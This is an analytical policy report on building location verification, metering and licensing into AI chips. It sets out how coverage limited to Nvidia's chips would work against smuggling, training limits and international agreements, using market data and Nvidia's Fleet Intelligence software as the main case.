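# Binding every AI chip vendor to a hardware governance regime

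## What the features do and who would have to adopt them

AI accelerators are processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's data-center GPUs (graphics processing units) are the best known, and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units) do the same kind of work. The largest AI systems need tens of thousands of these chips at once, very few companies can make them, and nobody can copy them like data or software. Regulating chips is therefore an attractive way for governments to control AI. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China through the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Smugglers evade the restrictions on a large scale. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that they moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

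Some researchers and legislators want to build part of the control over AI chips into the chips themselves. A governance feature is a function in hardware, firmware (the low-level software that runs a device) or ordinary software that lets someone verify or limit where or how a chip is used. The three main features proposed are location verification, metering and licensing. Much of the engineering discussion uses Nvidia's H100 as its example, but Nvidia has competitors. If regulators can locate, meter or license one vendor's chips but not another's, the benefit depends on their goal. Partial adoption can help them catch particular chips that have ended up where they shouldn't be. Because of how the features work, it does much less to help them know and limit how much computing somebody does in total.

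All three start from a root of trust, the small protected part of a chip that holds its secret identity and checks the first code it runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes how Nvidia fuses keys into the H100 at manufacture and how the chip verifies signed firmware when it starts. The keys also allow attestation, in which the chip cryptographically signs a statement about its identity and the software it is running. The signature check is a large part of why adoption depends on vendors, because neither a regulator nor another vendor can sign firmware for an Nvidia chip or a TPU.

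### Location

In ping-based location verification, a trusted server at a known place (a "landmark") sends a challenge to the chip over the internet. The chip signs a response with its private key and sends it back. The server checks the signature to establish which chip replied and records how long the exchange took.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calculates a chip's maximum distance from a landmark using the speed of signals in optical fiber, about 200 kilometers a millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds going each way, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometers of the landmark.

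The reply time gives only a maximum distance, since a chip in the next building could also take 10 milliseconds to reply over a congested line. But a maximum is often enough to rule out a country. Mainland China is more than 2,000 kilometers from Singapore at its nearest point, so a 10-millisecond reply to a Singapore landmark shows that the chip is not in mainland China. This would hold even if the owner had a radio link running at the speed of light in a vacuum, which raises the maximum to 1,500 kilometers. Ruling out China is harder from Seoul, where a landmark would need a reply in under 6 milliseconds because the Chinese port of Qingdao is only about 600 kilometers away. Using several landmarks narrows the location further, since the chip must lie where all their circles overlap.

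A chip in its declared location may still reply slowly, because internet traffic takes detours. IAPS traces a packet that traveled 11,050 kilometers from Moscow to a server in New York by way of Stockholm and Munich, though the straight-line distance is about 7,500 kilometers. IAPS expects that a test using the strictest bound, based on the speed of light in a vacuum, would fail to confirm that nearby chips are nearby, perhaps more than half the time.

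So verifiers will be tempted to loosen the threshold, and a cheat can use the slack. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for checking chips over mobile networks, estimates that each extra millisecond allows about 100 more kilometers of fiber. If a verifier accepts 25 milliseconds because ordinary traffic is slow, a chip 2,500 kilometers away on a straight private line can pass. A smuggler gains little by delaying replies, because a regulator can treat any chip whose replies fail to rule out a forbidden country as if it were there, as O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*.

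A worse problem is that an owner can extract a chip's private key and load it onto another device in a permitted country, which will then answer the pings. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognizing each GPU by physical quirks of its hardware instead of a stored key. They re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, though only in small-scale tests.

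Of the three features, location verification is by far the closest to routine use. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) lists it among the methods that could be working within about a year. Developers have already built a rudimentary version for the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is building its own. Even with better engineering, the method will work only once someone has installed the chip and connected it to a network, so it can't locate chips in crates or warehouses. Avellar and Grunewald assign both the firmware update and the landmark network to the chip companies, "e.g. NVIDIA or AMD", which in practice means each company would handle both for its own products.

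A coarser location check can work without the vendor. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, a 2026 paper, describes locating a rented GPU server by timing signals to it from many outside points and intersecting the resulting circles. The test accepted the true site and rejected 9 of 11 decoy locations around the world. This is good evidence that a location check can rely mostly on the physical limits on signal speed. The test is less useful against smuggling, because somebody with access to the server has to cooperate and a smuggler has no reason to.

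Partial adoption is useful here because each chip that replies provides evidence about itself, regardless of what other chips can do. If Nvidia's chips are the ones smugglers want, locating those alone would expose a lot of smuggling, at least until buyers switch to something else.

### Metering and licensing

Metering means recording how much computation a chip has done, in a form that others can check. In the process O'Gara and colleagues describe, the chip creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one in protected memory and gives out the public one before any measuring starts. As the chip runs, a meter counts something that tracks computation, such as clock cycles, arithmetic operations, bytes moved to memory or energy. The chip signs the count with its private key, and an outside verifier uses the public key to confirm that the count came from that chip and that nobody has altered it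 since.

The H100 already has counters for several of these quantities. Ansari rates them the weakest way to meter use by a determined cheat, because their designers meant them for debugging and left them accessible through firmware. Stronger designs put the meter in dedicated circuits. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate "guarantee processor" between the accelerator and the outside world, with a sealed enclosure around both that wipes the secret keys if anyone tries to break in.

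A signed count covers one chip, but the rules that metering would serve mostly concern totals. Executive Order 14110, which the US government issued in 2023 and revoked in January 2025, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If a developer did 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations of a training run on metered chips and another 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> on a different vendor's unmetered chips, the run would exceed that threshold, but the meters' counts would total less than the threshold even if they were accurate. Splitting a run between two kinds of chip takes engineering effort, but O'Gara and colleagues already list fragmenting work across data centers and providers as a way to hide a total.

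Collecting the evidence outside the chip does not avoid this problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording a cryptographic fingerprint of all the data entering and leaving a data center, which would remove the need for any vendor's meter. But an earlier version of the proposal, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), entirely excludes undeclared computing resources, so a verifier would still have to know that the data center exists.

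Licensing makes a chip's full operation depend on a renewable permission that an outsider signs and the chip checks, the reverse of their roles in metering. The license is a small file. In the design that O'Gara and colleagues describe, it contains the amount of work the chip may do, the chip's identity number, the license's serial number and the license provider's signature.

The chip has to store the provider's public key and its own identity number where the owner cannot change them, and keep a record of the last license it used. When a new license arrives, the chip checks the signature to block forgeries. It also checks that the identity number matches its own, so that an owner cannot use one license on more than one chip, and rejects past serial numbers, so that nobody can reuse an old license. A meter then counts down the allowance, and when it runs out, the chip stops or slows drastically.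 One design that Ansari cites cuts performance to 1 percent.

None of this requires a constant connection. Unplugging the network cable doesn't let an owner escape control, because a licensed chip stops by default unless the owner obtains a new license. An owner could defeat a system that relied on a "stop" signal by blocking the signal. *5G CATS* combines licenses with location checks through short "execution leases". A chip that misses a check suspends its work until it passes the next one, and its keys stay intact.

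Intel already sells something similar with Intel On Demand, which makes customers buy licenses to unlock certain functions of its chips. This shows that the basic mechanism works commercially, but a customer who defeats it just gets a product feature for free. A governance regime may have to withstand a government that has physical possession of the chip and years to spend on defeating the mechanism.

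*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of "security blocks" across each accelerator so that an attacker cannot defeat the off-switch by disabling a single block. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use at most 400 million, about half a percent of the 80 billion on an H100. The obstacles are therefore time and the design's unproven security, not silicon area. The paper describes a firmware version on existing chip security hardware as the fastest way to deploy an off-switch, but a less secure one.

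Ansari (April 2026) classes both on-chip metering and hardware-enforced licensing as "requires R&D". Ansari also repeats an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop the new chips, which would then take 4 more years to become widespread enough. The estimate is an informed guess about products that don't exist yet. If it holds, chips from a program started at the end of 2026 would be widespread enough between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

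Much as with location, licensing on one vendor's chips would achieve quite a lot in the meantime if the aim is to make stolen or diverted chips useless to whoever ends up with them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) has a larger aim, a "pause button" that would let governments or an international body halt large training runs by declining to renew licenses. If only one vendor's chips had the button, other vendors' chips would keep running, and their makers would gain a selling point.

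### The vendors and the production chain

In this field, the vendor is the company that designs an accelerator, whether or not it also manufactures or sells the chip. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell to any customer the law allows. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta design accelerators mainly for their own data centers, though outsiders can rent Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips through the cloud. Among smaller specialists, Cerebras makes a single processor from an entire silicon wafer, which other firms would cut into many chips, while startups such as Tenstorrent sell more conventional designs. Vendors outside the United States include Huawei in China, which designs the Ascend series, and Rebellions in South Korea.

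A feature that suits one of these companies may be nearly pointless for another. A chip that never leaves Google's buildings is a poor target for smugglers, so a regulator would learn little from locating it but could learn a great deal from metering it. Huawei's case differs because a US agency has no easy way to make it install anything.

Most vendors design their chips and have a foundry make them, usually TSMC in Taiwan. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts TSMC's share of the world's advanced semiconductors at over 90 percent as of 2023; Samsung and Intel also run advanced foundries. A packaging plant, often TSMC's own, then mounts the processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which comes almost entirely from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Server builders such as Dell, Super Micro and Lenovo assemble the packaged chips into machines.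 Some customers buy from the chip designer or the server builder. Others buy through a few large distributors and what Avellar and Grunewald describe as a diffuse worldwide network of resellers.

Chip designers decide whether the feature exists, but the bottlenecks that could be used to bind all of them at once are further along the supply chain, in production. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that these bottlenecks could ensure that every new chip carries a required mechanism. For chips already sold, it considers attaching a separate secure processor next to the accelerator, which would take perhaps one to two years to develop and another to mass-produce and fit. Someone would first have to find those chips, and the paper expects self-reporting, intelligence work and whistleblowers to be less reliable for this than catching chips at the factory.

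### Three routes to wide adoption

One vendor can act before the others, and Nvidia has begun to. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling In New Compliance Push* that Nvidia will require neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free monitoring tool. A vendor may do this out of self-interest. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips whose use regulators can monitor might face looser export rules, which would bring in more customers. Petrie and colleagues expect demand for better protection of AI models against theft to fund much of the same hardware. But neither motive obliges competitors to follow, and a competitor might attract buyers who would rather not be monitored.

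The second route is a common standard that several vendors build to and outsiders can test against. Industry has raised standardization mostly as a step that should come before legislation. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other groups asked a House committee for a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process" before Congress imposed requirements. The groups could be acting out of prudence or trying to delay requirements, and quite possibly both. A standard binds only the companies that choose to adopt it, unless big customers or a law require it.

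The third is a government mandate, which could apply to exports, domestic sales or production. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a mandate on production, through an agreement among the states where all the newest AI chips are made. Those states could then require security features in every one of these chips, regardless of who designed it.

A mandate can prescribe a method, or it can be performance-based, stating the result to be achieved and leaving the method to the company. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, tends toward the performance-based approach. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes the March 2026 text, which calls for a mechanism that "enables reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted" and allows several, including periodic on-site audits and ping-based checks.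 Rehman reads the bill as having the Commerce Department choose which one applies, so the resulting regulation could still prescribe a method.

A design-prescriptive mandate names the component or method vendors must use. It might require every vendor to build in the same security core, such as the open-source Caliptra. An inspector could then look for the same part in every chip. But that part would have to suit a GPU, a TPU and a Cerebras wafer, and the rule would need rewriting whenever someone broke the design or improved on it. Under a performance-based rule, each vendor can fit the feature to its own hardware, but the regulator has the harder job of deciding whether AMD's method and Google's are as trustworthy as Nvidia's.

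## Market data on whether features on Nvidia chips alone would be enough

Nvidia designs the chips that provide about two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. A governance feature on all of those chips could mostly achieve one regulatory goal but do very little for another, because the value of partial coverage depends on the goal.

The share of smuggled chips a regulator can catch rises in proportion to the share that have a governance feature, with no minimum coverage needed. Suppose a location check exposes half of the smuggled chips that have it. If 60 percent of smuggled chips have it, the regulator finds 30 percent of the total, and if 80 percent have it, the regulator finds 40 percent.

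A limit on training fails if a single developer can get enough uncovered chips for a forbidden run, so the size of the largest uncovered cluster matters more than the overall share of chips left uncovered. If licenses control 95 percent of the world's chips, the limit probably holds when the other 5 percent is spread across a thousand universities and hospitals, but a company with that entire 5 percent in its data centers can ignore the limit.

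Verifying an agreement between governments requires even wider coverage. Suppose two governments promise to keep their total training below some amount, and each wants proof that the other is complying. Even the scattered 5 percent is then a problem, because each uncovered chip adds to the training a government could hide, and neither side can tell whether the other's share of that 5 percent is really scattered.

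### Capacity by designer

The best public estimates come from the research group Epoch AI, whose *What you need to know about AI chips* (updated November 2026) puts total shipments by the five largest designers at about 20 million chips as of late 2025. Nvidia designed about half of them but supplied over 66 percent of the computing capacity, since its chips are more powerful than average. Capacity is a better measure than chip count for training limits and agreements, because they are about computation.

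Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips in H100-equivalents. Epoch divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can do each second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. In its example, a million TPU v7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents because each does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100.

The table below gives capacity by designer. The figures for the last quarter of 2025 come from Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, which uses the same unit. The totals add these figures to Epoch AI's January 2026 estimates for the earlier quarters and include Epoch's later correction for Amazon's chips.

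| Designer | Shipped in Q4 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Share | Total, 2022–2025 (H100-equivalents) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 66% | 13.6 million | 67% |
| Google | 976,000 | 22% | 3.8 million | 18% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5% | 1.2 million | 6% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 5% | 1.1 million | 6% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 3% | 0.7 million | 3% |

These five are almost the whole market. Meta and Microsoft also design chips for their own use, but Epoch AI leaves them out of its ownership figures because they make far fewer than Google and Amazon.

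Google's share of new capacity was larger than its share of the existing stock, and its output has kept growing. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Somala and You, 2026) estimates that about 800,000 TPUs shipped in the third quarter of 2026, with computing power equal to 2 million H100s, twice the previous quarter's total. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) finds that the computing power sold each quarter across the whole market has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that trend continued from the 4.5 million H100-equivalents of late 2025, the market would have reached about 9 million in the third quarter of 2026, and TPUs would still have been about 22 percent of it. So there is little sign yet that Nvidia is either losing its lead or driving the other vendors out of the market.

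None of the designers publishes full sales by chip model, so Epoch AI infers them. Its *Methodology* describes a different approach for each company. For Nvidia, Epoch takes the company's reported revenue from AI computing ($102 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025), splits it among chip models using remarks on earnings calls, and divides each part by an estimated price. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that by October 2025 the company had shipped, outside China, 4 million chips of the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation. Epoch's model gave 4.3 million and about 2.5 million, which is close enough for most purposes.

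Google doesn't disclose TPU volumes, so Epoch estimates them from the revenue of Broadcom, the chip company that oversees TPU production. Broadcom took in about $20 billion from AI chips and networking in its 2025 fiscal year. About 65 percent of that came from custom accelerators, and Epoch attributes around $12 billion to Google. Epoch then divides this by an estimated price per TPU, based on the cost of silicon, memory and packaging plus a guess at Broadcom's profit margin. An error at any step would affect the TPU estimate.

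The Amazon figure depends mainly on one line in the company's February 2026 earnings statement, which reported that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed". For Huawei, Epoch combines outside analysts' estimates, which vary widely. For 2025, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 800,000 Ascend chips, while the US Commerce Department gave a figure of 200,000. Epoch suspects that the lower number may count only chips made entirely within China.

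Most of Epoch's 90 percent intervals (the ranges it thinks 90 percent likely to contain the true number) extend about 1.5-fold in either direction. Its revisions give a better sense of the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in January 2026 the group raised its estimate of total TPU capacity by 36 percent after experts corrected its assumptions about which models were in production. In March it cut its count of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, removing about 740,000 H100-equivalents, more than some frontier developers had in total.

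Nvidia would lead even with errors of this size. If Google's true total were 1.5 times the estimate, Nvidia would still have about 61 percent of capacity. But the estimates are much too imprecise to use as an inventory.

### Which chips the frontier developers use

Sales data identify a chip's designer and, at best, its first buyer. That buyer may be a server assembler, and the chip may sit unused for months. Once it is running, its owner often rents it to someone else. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, while OpenAI and Anthropic owned very little of what they used. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented capacity as the cloud company's and leaves out smuggled chips.

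A chip's location doesn't show who is using it, because many of the largest systems are available remotely, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes. Sales and location data also don't show what chips are used for. Google's chips, for example, serve its search engine, advertising and cloud customers as well as its AI lab. Epoch AI estimates that the leading labs probably use less than half of the world's AI capacity.

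Epoch AI had to estimate chip use separately, from power disclosures, financial filings and its own analysis of data centers, and it published the estimates in September 2026. The table takes its capacity figures from Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and adds who designed most of each developer's chips.

| Developer | Capacity used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent interval | Main chip designers |
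|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Nvidia |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Nvidia |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Nvidia |

Google depends on Nvidia least. Its AI lab, Google DeepMind, trains and runs its models on TPUs, which gave Google more AI computing capacity at the end of 2025 than any other company. The interval for DeepMind is wide because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between the lab and other uses.

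Anthropic relied on Amazon's chips more than any other developer did. Amazon runs two large sites for it, in New Carlisle, Indiana, and Madison, Mississippi. Epoch estimates that together they held about a million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. That would be roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, well over half of all the computing power Anthropic used. Amazon has confirmed the chip type only for New Carlisle, so the use of Trainium2 at Madison is an inference.

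Anthropic is also moving heavily into TPUs. In October 2025, Anthropic and Google confirmed a deal that SemiAnalysis had earlier reported as demand for at least a million TPUs. *AI: Google's TPU Moment* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, a year later, tied roughly $400 billion of computing commitments to TPUs. Anthropic also uses Nvidia chips. Epoch AI lists it as the user of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1, a data center full of Nvidia GPUs.

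By contrast, at the end of 2025 OpenAI rented computing from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, whose AI clouds ran mostly on Nvidia hardware. It began to spread its purchases across more chip vendors during 2026. In September, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts that shipments of OpenAI's custom chip were increasing, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. In October, OpenAI said that it planned to buy TPUs. Oracle, one of its main suppliers, planned a first installation of 50,000 AMD accelerators, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google's TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*.

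A limit on training should cover OpenAI's custom chip even though the chip is for inference, meaning running finished models. Much of today's training consists of a model generating many attempts at a problem and learning from the ones that score well, and generating those attempts is inference.

The plans for the next two years are much bigger than anything already built. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* quotes Broadcom's finance chief on a partnership to supply more than 20 gigawatts of computing infrastructure for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025 was 1.9 gigawatts. If even half of the planned infrastructure is built, one or two of the largest chip fleets in the world will be non-Nvidia.

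Meta trains mainly on Nvidia chips. It also paid Broadcom about $987 million in 2024, around a seventh of what Google paid Broadcom, and Tan said the volume of Meta's custom chips was increasing too. Meta rents extra capacity from Google and CoreWeave, and SemiAnalysis has named it as a large TPU customer. SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models and was called xAI before SpaceX acquired it, built its data centers around Nvidia GPUs. It now rents some of that capacity to Anthropic and Google, so a location check on those chips would identify the correct building but point to SpaceXAI instead of the developer using them.

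Epoch has no comparable estimates of use by Chinese labs, so the figures here are national totals. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. Epoch's quarterly figures add up to about 380,000 H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips sold legally in versions designed for China, and about 700,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips in 2024 and 2025. So Nvidia chips, legal and smuggled, made up around half of China's capacity, and Huawei's about a third. Some analysts expect the share of domestic chips to grow until they dominate, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*.

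### A frontier training run without Nvidia

We can calculate whether the uncovered capacity could be used to get around a training limit. New Carlisle is a good test case because it is a single site used by one developer, and Amazon has confirmed what hardware is inside.

Epoch estimates that the site held about 714,000 Trainium2 chips in late December 2025. Each has about two-thirds of the H100's speed. An H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training, so a Trainium2 can do about 0.67 × 10<sup>15</sup>. Real training runs fall well short of the peak because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other, so assume that the site achieves 30 percent of it. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, which gives:

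714,000 × 0.67 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.3 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.1 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations

The largest known training run on Epoch AI's list is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. New Carlisle could have performed that many operations in about 40 days without any Nvidia accelerators. It could have passed the 10<sup>26</sup> reporting threshold in the revoked US executive order in about eight days.

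The result holds under conservative assumptions. If the site has 500,000 chips, the bottom of Epoch's range, and they run at only 20 percent of peak speed, they would still perform about 5.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days, slightly more than training Grok 4 took. Training in 8-bit numbers, which Epoch believes is now widespread at the major labs, would roughly double all of these totals.

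A limit on training has to hold against a developer that badly wants to break it, so it should be based on what a site can do, even if developers rarely use sites that way. Giving a whole site to one run for three months would be an odd commercial decision. OpenAI split its 2025 computing about evenly between research and serving customers, and in 2024 most of its research computing went to experiments rather than final training runs.

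A better objection is that Grok 4 dates from July 2025 and frontier runs have grown since. Epoch estimates that the computing they use grows about fivefold a year, so a run on trend at the end of 2026 would need around 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations. New Carlisle has also grown, to about 700,000 H100-equivalents, but would need about nine months for a run of that size. On the same assumptions, the Google TPUs that shipped in the third quarter of 2026 alone could together do about 4.7 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations in 90 days, though they won't all be in one place or under one company's control.

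Huawei's chips are further from the frontier, at least at any one site. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a Huawei data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, with 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest site in the world. The largest site in June 2025 had 300,000 H100-equivalents, and that record has doubled about every seven months. If Colossus 2 is on that trend, it has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents and Horinger has about 110,000. At that size, Horinger would need about six months to match the compute used to train Grok 4. That is slow for a company in a race, but a government that wants to train a model in secret might accept it.

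### What Nvidia-only coverage would do

Features on Nvidia chips alone would be worth having to counter smuggling. Reported cases overwhelmingly involve Nvidia chips, and the quantities are large. If location checks let the United States find and cut off half of the smuggled computing capacity in Epoch's median estimate, China would lose about a sixth of its AI computing capacity, whatever anyone did about TPUs or Trainium.

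Market data gives only a rough estimate of how much computing capacity has been smuggled. Epoch's 90 percent interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Trade records help a little. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. This gap is good evidence of large-scale smuggling, but an investigator can't use it to find a particular server. A location check would give the investigator somewhere to look if the chip answers it.

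At the end of 2025, Nvidia-only licensing would have controlled nearly all the chips that OpenAI and SpaceXAI trained on, some of those Anthropic used, and almost none at Google DeepMind. A rule that binds some leading developers but not their closest competitors mostly changes who does the largest training run, without capping its size.

Requiring the features only on Nvidia chips would also give the bound developers a reason to leave Nvidia, and by late 2026 they had an alternative in Google's TPUs. In the same week in October that OpenAI announced its plan to buy TPUs, Oracle became the first major cloud company besides Google to offer them. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory, perhaps the tightest constraint on production in late 2025, would slow the switch. But TPUs and Nvidia GPUs use memory from the same few companies, which could sell the memory Nvidia no longer needed to Google's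 suppliers.

If a feature needed new hardware, as secure meters and licenses probably do, covering even Nvidia's share would take time. Sales are growing 2.5-fold a year, so chips from the past twelve months make up about 60 percent of the total stock. If Nvidia put the feature into every chip it sold and kept its share of about two-thirds, the feature would reach only about 40 percent of the world's capacity after a year.

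Features on Nvidia chips alone would be even less adequate for verifying an agreement. At the end of 2025, chips not designed by Nvidia totaled about 6.9 million H100-equivalents. A training run the size of Grok 4's needs about 214,000 H100-equivalents, or 3 percent of that total, for 90 days at 30 percent of peak speed. An inspector with a perfect record of every Nvidia chip would still have to rule out a secret run on the others, and sales estimates aren't accurate enough for that. An error of 6 percent in the TPU total would be enough to hide the chips for such a run, and Epoch's January revision was six times that size.

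Very large sites are easier to account for. Epoch found and measured New Carlisle from satellite images and Amazon's statements, and the US government could order Amazon to report on it, so an inspector might not need features on the chips there. China is the harder case for a US-China agreement, because features on Nvidia's chips would leave about half of China's capacity unmetered. That includes some 700,000 H100-equivalents from Huawei, more than three times what the secret run would need.

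## Nvidia's own location checks in use

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its free software for monitoring GPUs. Congress had not passed a law requiring location checks, so this is a case of one vendor acting first. Nvidia announced the requirement within a year of confirming that the software existed, and the software works on chips it already sold. But Fleet Intelligence covers only a small share of Nvidia's chips so far, depends heavily on customers' cooperation, and doesn't cover other vendors' chips.

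### From optional to required

Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in, according to The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). Nvidia's own announcement described an "opt-in" service that would help data centers control their power use, find hot spots and replace failing parts. It barely mentioned location and did not mention smuggling.

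The White House and members of both parties in Congress wanted action on smuggling, while China's cybersecurity regulator had called Nvidia in to ask whether its chips contained backdoors. Nvidia said that customers would install the software themselves and that its servers could receive data but not send commands to a chip. It also denied that its GPUs contained tracking hardware, backdoors or a kill switch.

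The product was called Nvidia GPU Health during early testing. It became generally available under its current name in May 2026, and customers could still choose not to use it.

That began to change in November. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud providers in the region now had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. Later that month, after BIS issued new rules on remote access to chips, Nvidia reportedly told Dell, Supermicro and other server makers to suspend shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*). The reported halt was a response to the rules and unrelated to Fleet Intelligence, but it suggests how much leverage Nvidia has over buyers in the region, even those who never deal with it directly.

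The November 30 announcement extended the requirement to all neoclouds outside the United States. Nvidia said the tool would let customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. It also promised to keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery, and created a national security team and the post of chief compliance officer. Three days later, Jensen Huang cited Fleet Intelligence before the Senate Banking Committee as part of Nvidia's answer to smuggling, as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

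### What the software collects

A customer installs a program, called the agent, on every server that contains GPUs and registers it with Nvidia. The agent reads the hardware's temperature, power draw, utilization and errors, and sends these readings (the telemetry) to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The service keeps the data for 365 days by default, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*. Customers can see their machines on a dashboard and download an inventory.

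Telemetry alone is weak evidence to an outsider, because it comes from software on a machine that the customer controls. Attestation is stronger. According to Nvidia's technical introduction, the agent requests measurements of the GPU's current state, which the GPU signs using certificates that trace back to Nvidia's root of trust. The agent sends the signed measurements to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which compares them with reference values that Nvidia produced when it built the firmware and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs once a day or whenever the customer requests it.

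A pass is good evidence that the GPU is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration, but it doesn't measure how much work the chip has done. Fleet Intelligence records utilization, but an inspector couldn't rely on those figures to measure that work because they reach Nvidia as ordinary telemetry.

Attestation in Fleet Intelligence works on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Hopper chips such as the H100 can send telemetry but can't use the attestation check, even though they contain their own signing keys. This gap is serious because Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips outside China by October 2025. The agent's code is public, so a dishonest operator could write a version that keeps reporting Hopper chips after they have left the building. Doing the same with a Blackwell chip would require forging its signature or extracting its key.

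A signature identifies a chip but doesn't locate it, so Nvidia also needs timing. A company official told Reuters in 2025 that the software would estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as other internet services do. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* also describes the system as using latency to assess whether chips are in authorized places. This method should be able to distinguish many countries, but not neighboring data centers.

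By contrast, the operator supplies the location shown on the customer's dashboard. Fleet Intelligence groups servers into "compute zones", which can stand for a data center, a state or a country. Nvidia's *Usage* guide lists the zone as an optional field that the operator fills in when registering a server, and its *Inventory* guide describes how the service displays whatever zone the agent sends. An operator could label a server in Shenzhen "Singapore". The label helps an honest company organize its machines, but an auditor would need the timing data to check it, and neither guide describes how Nvidia collects or reports that data.

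The operator can also stop reporting with a single command, which deletes the agent's credentials. Nvidia then receives nothing more until someone registers the server again. Operators can have ordinary reasons to do this, such as retiring a machine. But it makes the tool's usefulness against smuggling depend on someone noticing which chips have stopped reporting.

Suppose a neocloud buys 10,000 GPUs and 9,400 of them report from the right country. The other 600 might be spares, broken, still in their boxes, or in China. The software can't distinguish between these cases, but it narrows the chips inspectors need to ask about from 10,000 to 600. To identify those 600, Nvidia has to know which serial numbers the company bought, and many chips pass through server builders and resellers before they reach the buyer.

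Nvidia can't switch off a missing chip if it turns up in China. Tom's Hardware noted this limit when Nvidia first described the software, but added that the data might still help Nvidia work out how the chip got there. Fleet Intelligence therefore provides a form of location verification but nothing like licensing.

### How much it covers

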